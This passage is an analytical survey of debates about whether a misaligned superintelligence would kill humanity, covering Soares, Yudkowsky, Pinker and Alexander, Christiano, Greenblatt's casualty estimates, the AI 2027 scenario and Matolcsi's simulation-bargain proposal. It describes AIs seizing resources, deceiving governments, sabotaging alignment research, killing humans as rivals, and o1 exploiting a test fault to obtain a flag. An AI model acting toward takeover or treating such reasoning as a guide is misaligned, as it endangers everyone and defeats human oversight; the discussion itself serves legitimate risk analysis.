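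Yudkowsky also doubts that training would produce an agent whose goals were all limited. He expects a jumble of perhaps a hundred different wants. Even if the rest were limited, one would be enough to cause trouble if the agent could always satisfy it slightly better by using more energy. He thinks that wants without limits are simpler than wants with built-in limits on space, time and effort, and so more likely to arise. This is plausible for a goal that somebody writes as a formula, but less obvious for a network that learns from human writing, where people very often want enough of something and then stop.

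Yudkowsky's less technical argument is that persistence helps solve hard problems. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model looked around the network, found another fault that let it start the program itself, and told the program to print the flag. Yudkowsky says o1 had learned this kind of tenacity from training that rewarded correct answers to difficult questions, because checking its work, backing up and trying another way all help a model find those answers.

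Yudkowsky compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything about pawns. Someone could build a version that gave a few away once a win was certain, but it would be more complicated. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer persistent systems. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

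This is a good reason to expect that successful AI systems won't give up easily, but it is weaker evidence that they will never be finished. The o1 model was resourceful in getting the flag, but its task ended when it succeeded, and a company could make a lot of money from a system that worked tirelessly on a problem and then stopped. The risk is greater when the task has no natural end, such as making as much profit as possible, or when a system learns to value something like a high score that it can always make more secure.

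### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had long been sceptical of stories in which AI destroys humanity. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he called most such stories "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material.

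One of his arguments is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing superintelligence.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his argument requires only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If later models keep improving, they will eventually exceed humans, and he sees no good reason to think that progress will stop just short of that point. In 2022, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't learn to solve problems such as adding one trophy to two others on a table, and Alexander disagreed. GPT-4 could do it easily, and Alexander notes that an OpenAI model slightly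 more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals. The same is true across generations of AI models. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each skill.

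Alexander's argument is stronger on this point. A mechanism doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous, only at things like planning, engineering and persuasion. Pinker is right that no mind can work out all the facts about the world by thinking alone. But a superintelligence that had to do experiments would need laboratories, instruments and energy, which would give it another reason to acquire resources.

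Pinker's other main point is that the desire to dominate is a separate motive that doesn't come with intelligence. In his 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he criticized people for imagining that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that Pinker hadn't understood the other side.

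The commenter is right that the argument doesn't require a lust for power. Pinker's point follows from the orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent machine to have no desire to rule over others. The coffee robot resists being switched off because it wants to deliver coffee. But whether an AI wants power for its own sake or only as a means still matters for predicting what it would do. A man who loves power may risk everything to get it, while a machine that wants power only as a means will seek it only when it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks and risks, and will drop the plan as soon as another looks better.

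Bostrom meant the paperclip story as an illustration, so it doesn't deserve the scorn that Pinker could fairly direct at a forecast. Alexander's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, is a forecast he wrote with others in 2025, and it doesn't involve paperclips. Pinker's long reply from November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with a passage from *AI 2027*. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It builds around the remaining humans for about three months, then decides they are too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons.

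Alexander and Pinker agree more on policy than their letters might suggest. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagree much more about extinction, which Alexander has put at between a one in five and a one in three chance.

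## How could indifference be enough to kill everyone?

The elimination argument needs its fifth premise, that taking the world's resources would kill humans, because a machine with good reason to take those resources might still have no reason to harm anybody. It could use the deserts and the asteroids and ignore people. Soares defends the premise in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), where he imagines an AI that gives no weight to humans or any other sentient creature. He considers whether it might let people live simply because it had no reason to go out of its way to kill them.

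Soares argues that an indifferent superintelligence wouldn't have to go out of its way to kill everyone. Its industry would use up the sunlight that people depend on. It could burn living things for energy. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Soares calls our deaths "overdetermined", meaning that any one of these would be enough, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to explain why none of them would kill us. His argument here assumes that AI will be indifferent. When commenters pressed him on this assumption, he replied that he had defended that part of the argument elsewhere.

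### Heat and darkness

"We tend to die as a side effect," Soares said of such an AI on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The simplest side effect is heat. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) puts humanity's energy use at 16.8 trillion watts, or about 0.033 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to Columbia University's *Solar Radiation & The Earth's Energy Balance*, so our waste heat hardly matters at present.

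Suppose machines start with the same energy use as ours and double it n times. Their waste heat in watts per square metre will be

0.033 × 2ⁿ.

After ten doublings this is 34 watts per square metre, or 14% of the absorbed sunlight. The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it would have to become about 10°C hotter to radiate 14% more. After 13 doublings the machines would give off 270 watts per square metre, more than the Sun supplies, and the same rule gives an average surface temperature of about 75°C. This crude estimate leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, but no one could farm at such temperatures.

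How soon this could happen depends on how fast the machines' economy grows. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, so ten doublings would take two centuries. *AI 2027* assumes that a robot economy run by superintelligences could double in about a year without human help. It treats a doubling time of a few weeks as possible later, since some plants and insects multiply that quickly. At one doubling a month, the machines would need less than a year to heat the planet by 10°C.

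The calculation also assumes an energy source other than the sunlight that already falls on the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine factories spreading over the floor of shallow seas and running on nuclear fusion, fueled by hydrogen from the water. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

But panels need land. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* estimates that all the world's crops, forests, wild plants, plankton and existing solar panels capture about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. A panel that converts a fifth of the light into electricity would capture about 40 times that share. An AI that wanted electricity and didn't care about food would have an obvious reason to replace every field with panels.

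Soares's example is a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors surrounding the Sun. He writes that the AI wouldn't need anyone's body for fuel because "consuming the sun works just fine." By the fourth-power rule, blocking even a tenth of the sunlight would cool the Earth by seven or eight degrees, and a complete sphere would freeze it. Building the sphere would require far more advanced technology than ruining the climate, since the machines would have to mine and launch enormous amounts of material. But even if the AI took a thousand years to finish, the sphere would still end all farming on Earth.

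In a reply to Soares's post, Christiano thought the wrecked climate was more important than the Dyson sphere and easier to believe. He is probably right, because the same expansion would wreck the climate before it produced a Dyson sphere.

One AI would be enough to cause either disaster, and having several might not help. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if only some of the AIs in power wanted to expand quickly, they would still do so unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them. A few people might survive for a while in sealed shelters with their own reactors, but they would need spare parts, and the factories would still be spreading.

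### Seven days of sunlight

Soares also proposes that an AI would use the biosphere (all living things) as fuel. He recalled that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area, but warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. The estimate is easy to check against published figures.

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which 470 billion are in living things on land. Schramski and colleagues count 35 billion joules of chemical energy for each tonne of carbon. The energy in living things on land is therefore

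470 × 10⁹ tonnes × 35 × 10⁹ joules per tonne ≈ 1.6 × 10²² joules.

The ocean covers 71% of the planet, which leaves about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land. Dividing the energy from burning by this area gives about 110 million joules per square metre. *The energy balance over land and oceans*, which combines climate models with direct measurements, puts the average sunlight reaching the land at 184 watts per square metre, or about 16 million joules a day. So burning the average square metre releases about as much energy as it receives from the sun in seven days.

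Soares's figure of ten was close, and it is defensible if we compare electricity instead of raw energy. A solar panel might convert a fifth of the sunlight and a power station two fifths of the fuel's energy, which would make the ratio 14. The ratio is an average, and places differ widely. A forest contains far more fuel than a desert, and the energy in the sea's living things amounts to less than an hour of sunlight.

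Burning the plants on a piece of land yields energy once, while solar panels there could collect sunlight every day. An AI that planned to cover the land with panels anyway would gain a head start of a week or two by burning the plants first.

Compared with the Sun, the biosphere is tiny. Its 550 billion tonnes of carbon hold about 1.9 × 10²² joules. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the Sun's output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, so

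energy from the Sun in one second / energy in the biosphere ≈ 20,000.

The Sun takes 50 millionths of a second to give off as much energy as all living things contain. Why would a superintelligence bother with the biosphere?

Soares replies that this is the wrong comparison. The AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can harvest both. If it is completely indifferent to living things, it only has to ask whether

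energy gained by harvesting > energy spent on harvesting.

Soares's test does not depend on how much the AI already has. A billionaire can pick up a banknote from the pavement without giving up any of his fortune.

The test is correct for an AI with machinery to spare. But early on, a robot felling trees couldn't also build solar panels, so the AI would have to weigh the energy from the trees against the panels it gave up. The biosphere's energy, about 36 years of humanity's present use, would be most valuable to the AI at that stage. Later the AI would have plenty of robots, but the energy would hardly matter to it. Soares thinks even a small gain in speed could be valuable, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that set off sooner would reach more of them, but Christiano calls the gain from burning the biosphere a rounding error.

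Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans contain only 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, about one part in 9,000 of the total in all living things. Burning everyone would power today's civilization for about 35 hours. Each person would supply roughly 77 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car's battery holds, and a search for somebody hiding in a mountain bunker could easily use more than that. By Soares's test, then, an AI that wanted only energy would burn the forests but not chase people who were hard to catch, though most of them would starve anyway.

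The famous sentence about atoms therefore describes one of the less likely ways for an indifferent machine to kill us. Unlike burning wood, building something useful out of a human body would take new nanotechnology, and one commenter on Soares's post doubts it will ever be efficient enough. People are in much more danger of losing the land, air and sunlight they live on than of being used as raw material.

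### Would it have to kill people to be safe from them?

Humans would matter to a superintelligence much more as a possible threat than as fuel, because they might build a rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to make everything it built strong enough to withstand whatever humans made next.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the aim more broadly. They expect the AI to remove humanity's ability to create competitors or do things like detonate nuclear weapons near its factories. Killing everyone would achieve this, but so might destroying the chip factories and large data centres and preventing anyone from rebuilding them. People could go on living without advanced chips, but they couldn't build a superintelligence. Soares considered a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and kept at a low level of technology forever, but he thought it unlikely.

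His reason is that the AI would have to watch people permanently. They would look for ways around the monitoring, and some of them would be clever. He asks in a footnote, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

Another commenter replied that guarding people would be very cheap for an advanced society of AIs. Even several superintelligent police for every human, the commenter wrote, would not cost much compared with the energy a human body uses. That is about 100 watts. If an artificial guard could run on the 20 watts that a human brain needs, 100 watts would pay for five guards per person. For eight billion people, the total would be

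8 × 10⁹ people × 100 watts = 0.8 trillion watts.

This is about 5% of the energy humanity uses today, but only two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. The guards might be a real burden for an AI that had just won control of the Earth, but they would be a negligible one for an AI that had surrounded the Sun.

Killing people has risks as well. We can express each option's costs and dangers as a share of everything the AI hopes to gain. It should prefer killing if

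cost of killing + expected loss if the attack goes wrong < cost of guarding + expected loss if the guards fail.

Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. If so, the right-hand side is at most about a billionth, even if serious trouble would make the AI lose everything. Attacking eight billion people would be the better choice only if it carried even less risk for the AI. An AI that still faced governments with nuclear weapons could not be that confident an attack was safe.

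But an AI with reliable guards already watching everyone could probably kill them all at almost no risk, and it would then permanently save the electricity the guards use. If it gave human survival no weight, that small saving would be reason enough, so Soares is right about this case. Guarding people would take few resources, but that would protect them only if the AI had some reason, however slight, to keep them alive.

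The timing also depends on technology. According to an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, an AI that killed everyone before it could do every job in its own supply chain might destroy itself, because nobody would be left to make its chips or repair its power stations. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine avoids this mistake. It first hires people for small tasks that raise no suspicion, then builds supply chains and factories that it controls completely, and only then takes away humanity's power to interfere.

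They expect an AI to prefer fast plans because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. They see no reason why an AI would choose a method as slow as persuading humanity to stop having children, which some people worry about. This is a good argument against waiting a hundred years, but an AI could also confiscate the world's advanced chips quickly.

The removal argument is most convincing for an AI with no equals, since humans would then be the only likely source of a rival. If several superintelligences existed, the others would threaten each one more than anything people might build, although they could still agree to prevent new ones from being built.

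### An impediment in 2030

The takeover in *AI 2027* shows how some of these motives might combine. An American AI called Agent-5 aims to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, including by gathering resources and eliminating threats. Agent-5 and its Chinese rival persuade their governments to replace them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve humanity, but it carries out a bargain between the two AIs.

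For a time life is excellent. Most diseases are curable, and people without jobs receive a generous income. Meanwhile the robot economy fills its special industrial zones and large parts of the ocean, until only the places where people live are left. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand there too, but it soon finds that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

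Consensus-1 kills humans because they are in the way of its factories and killing them is easier than continuing to build around them. It doesn't seem to act in self-defence, since by then everybody knows that humans would lose a war with the AIs, and hardly anyone would resist. The scenario assumes very fast growth, complete control over governments and the military, and a single AI in charge by the end.

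AI 2027 doesn't assume total indifference, though. The robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Agent-4's successors also breed human-like creatures, as different from us as corgis are from wolves, that sit in office-like settings and approve of everything the AIs do. A machine that wanted such creatures would have a kind of preference about humans, but satisfying it wouldn't keep any actual human alive. Soares makes the same distinction when he says that if an AI kept only an improved imitation of humanity, he would count that as killing us.

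Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives advanced new technology to the AIs but not to people. If people had it too, he argues, a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered in the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in this ending humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so people have no powerful AI that would defend them. Any research on the problem comes too late, and the AIs may sabotage it.

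Buterin's objection applies to the fourth premise, that a superintelligence could take control despite human resistance. Even if he is right, the attack might kill a very large number of people before it failed.

### Races and weak machines

Christiano accepts that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. But he thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally, for resources, is less likely than three other scenarios: AIs may fight one another, weak AIs may need to kill people to win, or AIs may have a particular preference that conflicts with human survival. For example, they might be too impatient to delay their expansion, want to turn the Earth specifically into a data centre, or dislike humans.

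Conflict between AIs changes the value of speed. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each have an economy that doubles every week. One of them stops for two weeks to move its factories away from farmland, and the other keeps going. The second economy will then be

2² = 4

times as large as the first, and its owner may be able to take everything. If a single AI had stopped for the same two weeks, it would merely have reached each later stage two weeks late. An AI might therefore be willing to spare people when it was alone but unwilling to take the time when it had a rival.

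Soares thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. The disagreement is about how evenly matched the leading AIs will be. It has little to do with indifference, because a race could kill people even if every AI in it would have preferred them to live.

A weak AI might also find it harder to take control without violence. Christiano suggests that it might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or that killing people might be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. A superintelligence with overwhelming power would have gentler methods. Another commenter on Soares's post adds that the first AI to attempt extermination might be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt would warn the survivors, but Greenblatt notes that it could also kill many people.

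Greenblatt has put rough numbers on the various causes, all on the assumption that misaligned AIs do take over:

| Cause | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |

Together these give about a one in four chance of extinction, and he expects about half of all people to die on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are one informed person's guesses. His estimate for industrial expansion already allows for a good chance that the AIs would have some reason to keep people alive. He thinks everyone would die if they had no such reason.

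Greenblatt's ranking looks different from Christiano's, but his first row includes deaths from industrial races, which Christiano would count as conflict. Fighting might kill huge numbers of people and still be less likely than industrial growth to kill everyone, because an AI that fights humans for control can stop once they have lost, while industrial growth would continue.

More AIs could also mean more chances for a deal. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of *AI 2027* with several leading companies, two misaligned AIs gain control of weapons in many countries and help terrorists make deadly viruses. They estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3, an American AI loyal to people, a deal in which they leave the Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts, and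 humanity survives.

The two AIs in this story care little about the Earth. They spare it because a guaranteed three quarters of space is much better for them than a 10% chance of everything. People also have a powerful AI, Elara-3, negotiating for them. If Elara-3 had been indifferent too, the three AIs could have divided the universe without anyone asking for the Earth to be left out.

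## What would it cost to spare humanity, and would slight concern be enough?

The two hostile AIs in that story gave up the Earth because it was a tiny part of what they hoped to win. Many people expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone for a similar reason, even if nobody bargains for us. They think the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence would lose little by giving up one planet.

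We can calculate how much it would miss. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread out over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a hole facing the Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy.

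Keeping people alive without preserving the Earth would take far less power, since all human bodies together use only about 800 gigawatts. Crops turn little of the light they receive into food, but even if the AI had to supply a thousand times as much energy in light as people got from food, it would need only two trillionths of the Sun's output.

### Asking a rich man for $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible and often argue that space has room for everyone. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 parts in ten billion, to the same share of a billionaire's fortune. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so the equivalent share was $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would refuse if you asked him for $77, although he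 would never notice the loss.

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, though he doesn't mean that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do so mainly because he wanted it, not because he has $170 billion. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, we couldn't count on his generosity, because he could pay for about 2.2 billion things and there are far more possible things than that.

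This is a good answer to people who rely on the size of the Solar System alone. If an AI gives human survival no weight, sparing people would still use some resources and gain the AI nothing. Yudkowsky adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large, since 800 gigawatts is only about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

But the same figures look very different if the AI cares slightly. Arnault might well spend $77 on something he only mildly wanted.

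### A trace of concern

Christiano made this the centre of his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, he wrote, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate" the incidental effects of grabbing more resources. Humanity's survival would then depend on whether the AI had a slight wish for people to survive or a slight dislike of them.

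He thought that an AI would mostly lose time by sparing humanity, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something more like a month than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. That is one part in five billion of everything an AI could ever get to, so a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. Giving humanity the whole Sun forever would take away far less. Those figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, and if each has 100 billion stars, the Sun is less than one part in 10²⁰ of the reachable stars.

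Christiano expects an AI to have some concern for humans mainly because humans have so much concern for things other than themselves. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we would collectively spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or showing respect to gods that we are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds form preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. He knows of no intelligent system that we could confidently expect not to care at all.

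In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people kill cows for meat but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit, and that most people care a little about what the cows want. This kindness evolved without anyone designing it. So even if developers fail to give an AI the values they intend, it might acquire some kindness by accident, particularly after learning from human writing and being rewarded for seeming kind. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of our history that AI training won't repeat. Christiano replied that if ten different accidents each made us kinder, other minds probably had some helpful accidents of their own.

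One example of a kind species can't tell us how common kindness is, but it makes it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI would have none. Soares is much more pessimistic. He thinks getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, after it has become extremely capable and reflected on its values, is almost as hard as giving it good values.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They agree that people can care a little about almost anything. For example, their book has a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. But they mostly guess that AIs won't pick up preferences so freely from the ideas in their training text.

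Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Slight concern for humans wouldn't help much in a conflict, because an AI fighting for control may have far more than a billionth of its resources at stake.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research turn this reasoning into numbers. He thinks it 85% likely that AIs that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else gave them a reason. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at 20%. So the chance that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough to protect people from industrial expansion is

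0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to people. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 0.72. After allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

A slight motive to spare humanity could fail in several ways. The AI might be impatient. If it cares 10% less about everything for each year it has to wait, it loses almost 1% of the total value by delaying a month, about 500 million times as much as a patient AI would lose from the lost galaxies. Greenblatt points out that very impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Several AIs might be racing each other to build up industry. Or the AI might never get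 round to acting on the motive. Human organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work, though Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would probably be better at this.

He then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people killed is

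0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Some of these cases count as survival only in a loose sense. A barely motivated AI might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, called uploads. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the people would accept it on reflection, but he does count it as death if the AI rewires someone's brain to make them approve of it.

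His estimates have changed several times, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate, assuming an AI takeover | Many deaths | Extinction or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, under Soares's 2023 post | 50% chance that over 99% of people die | about 33% chance that everyone dies |
| Greenblatt, later edit | 40% chance that over half die | 20% chance that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | about half of people die on average | 25% chance that everyone dies |
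| Greenblatt, later comment on the notes | 35% chance that over half die from industrial expansion alone | about 25% chance of something like extinction |

In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he also separated the two kinds of motive. He gave a 35% chance that the AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that payment from elsewhere would be a sufficient incentive, provided that the AIs cared about such deals and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

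1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84,

which is close to his original 85%. But he agrees that they are correlated. If humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against both. Without the payments, the chance of a sufficient motive falls to 35%, so most of his optimism depends on deals with beings that nobody has ever met.

One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. The reader saw only a 1% chance that training would make an AI care about people, reasoning that if training had worked that well, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover.

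Greenblatt doesn't think any of this should change what people do about AI. He considers a takeover well worth preventing whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine tenths.

### A tiny share can be a whole galaxy

So far, "caring slightly" has meant being willing to spend a slight share of one's resources. A commenter on the notes called equating the two a fallacy. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and the shop charges the same for both. Unless you get tired of peaches, you will buy only peaches rather than fill 1% of your basket with apples.

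Let W be the resources an AI expects to control, x the fraction it would lose by sparing people, and h the value it places on their survival. If every galaxy is worth as much to it as the one before, and we count one galaxy as one unit of value, it will spare people only if

h > xW.

A billionth of the 15 billion galaxies within reach is 15 galaxies. An AI could like people quite a lot and still prefer having those 15 galaxies to sparing humanity.

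Now suppose that the AI has diminishing returns, so that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it. Its value is then the logarithm of what it has, and it spares people if

h > ln W − ln[(1 − x)W] = −ln(1 − x) ≈ x.

W now cancels out, so however rich the AI is, sparing people is worthwhile if it values their survival at more than a billionth of what it would gain by multiplying its resources by about 2.7. The commenter complained that Greenblatt tacitly assumes something like this second case.

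The reader who doubted that training would produce concern unintentionally gave a good example of the difference. The reader imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, far more than the Solar System is worth to it, so the reader expected it to slow down and spare us. But eight million stars are worth just as much to it. Delay loses the AI three galaxies a year, with 100 billion stars in each, so it would lose eight million stars in 14 minutes. It would therefore kill people if sparing them meant a month's delay.

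Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that would make an AI give up a billionth of its resources even after it learned how much it could do with them, and that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. He agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't have this concern, since it would see no reason to favour people just because they were already using the atoms. But humans often care about more than that. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would take so few resources.

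His critics thought this was a human quirk. People are insensitive to scale, and will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. One commenter argued that a mind this insensitive to scale in all its reasoning would be too bad at other things to become a superintelligence. Another objected that an AI might care about billions of other things as much as it cared about humans, and so might not have a billionth of its resources to spare for each.

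The objection is strong against an AI that is merely fond of people, because the AI would weigh that fondness against everything else it could do with a galaxy. It is much weaker against an AI with a firm rule about how to treat creatures that already exist, because such an AI would not need to compare eight billion lives with eight million stars. A commenter on Soares's post describes such a motive as respect for boundaries. It wouldn't lead an AI to create humans if there were none, but it would stop the AI from harming any it found, and it would protect octopus people in the same way. This is close to the firm aversion to killing that Carlsmith thinks might be enough.

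### A humanity it would like better

An AI that cares about people may still not want the people who exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved version. He compares this with what people might do for nature if they had the power. They might preserve the wilderness but end the suffering of wild animals, which would make it very different from the wilderness we know. One of Greenblatt's readers made the same point by noting that some people who would like a pet are satisfied with a plush toy.

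Christiano and Soares argued about this at length. Soares imagined humans meeting a young alien species. He doubted that we would just give the aliens what they wanted, and guessed that we would teach them the meaning of friendship instead. Christiano answered that if most people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, those people would try something else. He thought one could work out that someone doesn't want to be murdered without a complete theory of what they really want.

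Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI with the wrong values might warp existing humans in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He also worried that an AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to make good ones.

An AI with little motivation to spare humanity might keep people only as uploads, even if they wanted to keep their bodies, because uploads would take fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while uploads might take about a trillionth. He thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would normally preserve the Earth anyway, because the difference is so small. Another reader suspected that many people, especially religious ones, would find uploading more frightening than an ordinary death.

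The AI might store the copies without running them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history might preserve our brains "in amber" or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. They mostly expect the AI to kill us, but they don't rule out its preserving us in one of these ways.

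Christiano seems to be right that the wish not to be killed is easy to understand. But that protects people only if the AI cares about their wishes in particular, and Soares's examples show that there are many other things about humans an AI could care about.

### Rewards from far away

The other motive in Greenblatt's estimate is payment. David Matolcsi gives a detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom discusses a version of it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

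Suppose humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wants these humans to run many simulations of worlds like ours, in which an AI with the wrong values has just taken over. If the simulated AI promptly changes its own code so that it will never harm the humans on its Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

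An AI that really had taken over the world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI doesn't have to care about people at all. It only has to want planets.

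Matolcsi recognizes that an AI that spares humanity may lose more from the delay than from giving up the planet. If other civilizations are expanding towards us from about 100 million light years away, a year's delay could lose an AI up to one part in a hundred million of what it could otherwise reach. He thinks successful humans would be willing to give up one part in ten million, again ten times the AI's loss.

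This is a form of acausal trade, a deal in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. The successful humans might live in another branch of history, if quantum mechanics makes history split into branches, as some physicists believe. Christiano mentions a related idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If an AI's decision to be kind is evidence that similar minds elsewhere will decide the same way, the AI may have a reason to be kind to whatever those minds value. Soares says this has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

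He has more specific doubts about Matolcsi's plan. Even if we think humanity has a 20% chance of building safe AI, the share of branches starting from today that succeed could be far smaller. Our civilization may not be up to the task, in which case almost every branch fails. If success would have needed 75 coin tosses to come out differently, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed. Its people could trade away everything they had and hardly get the rest of us one star.

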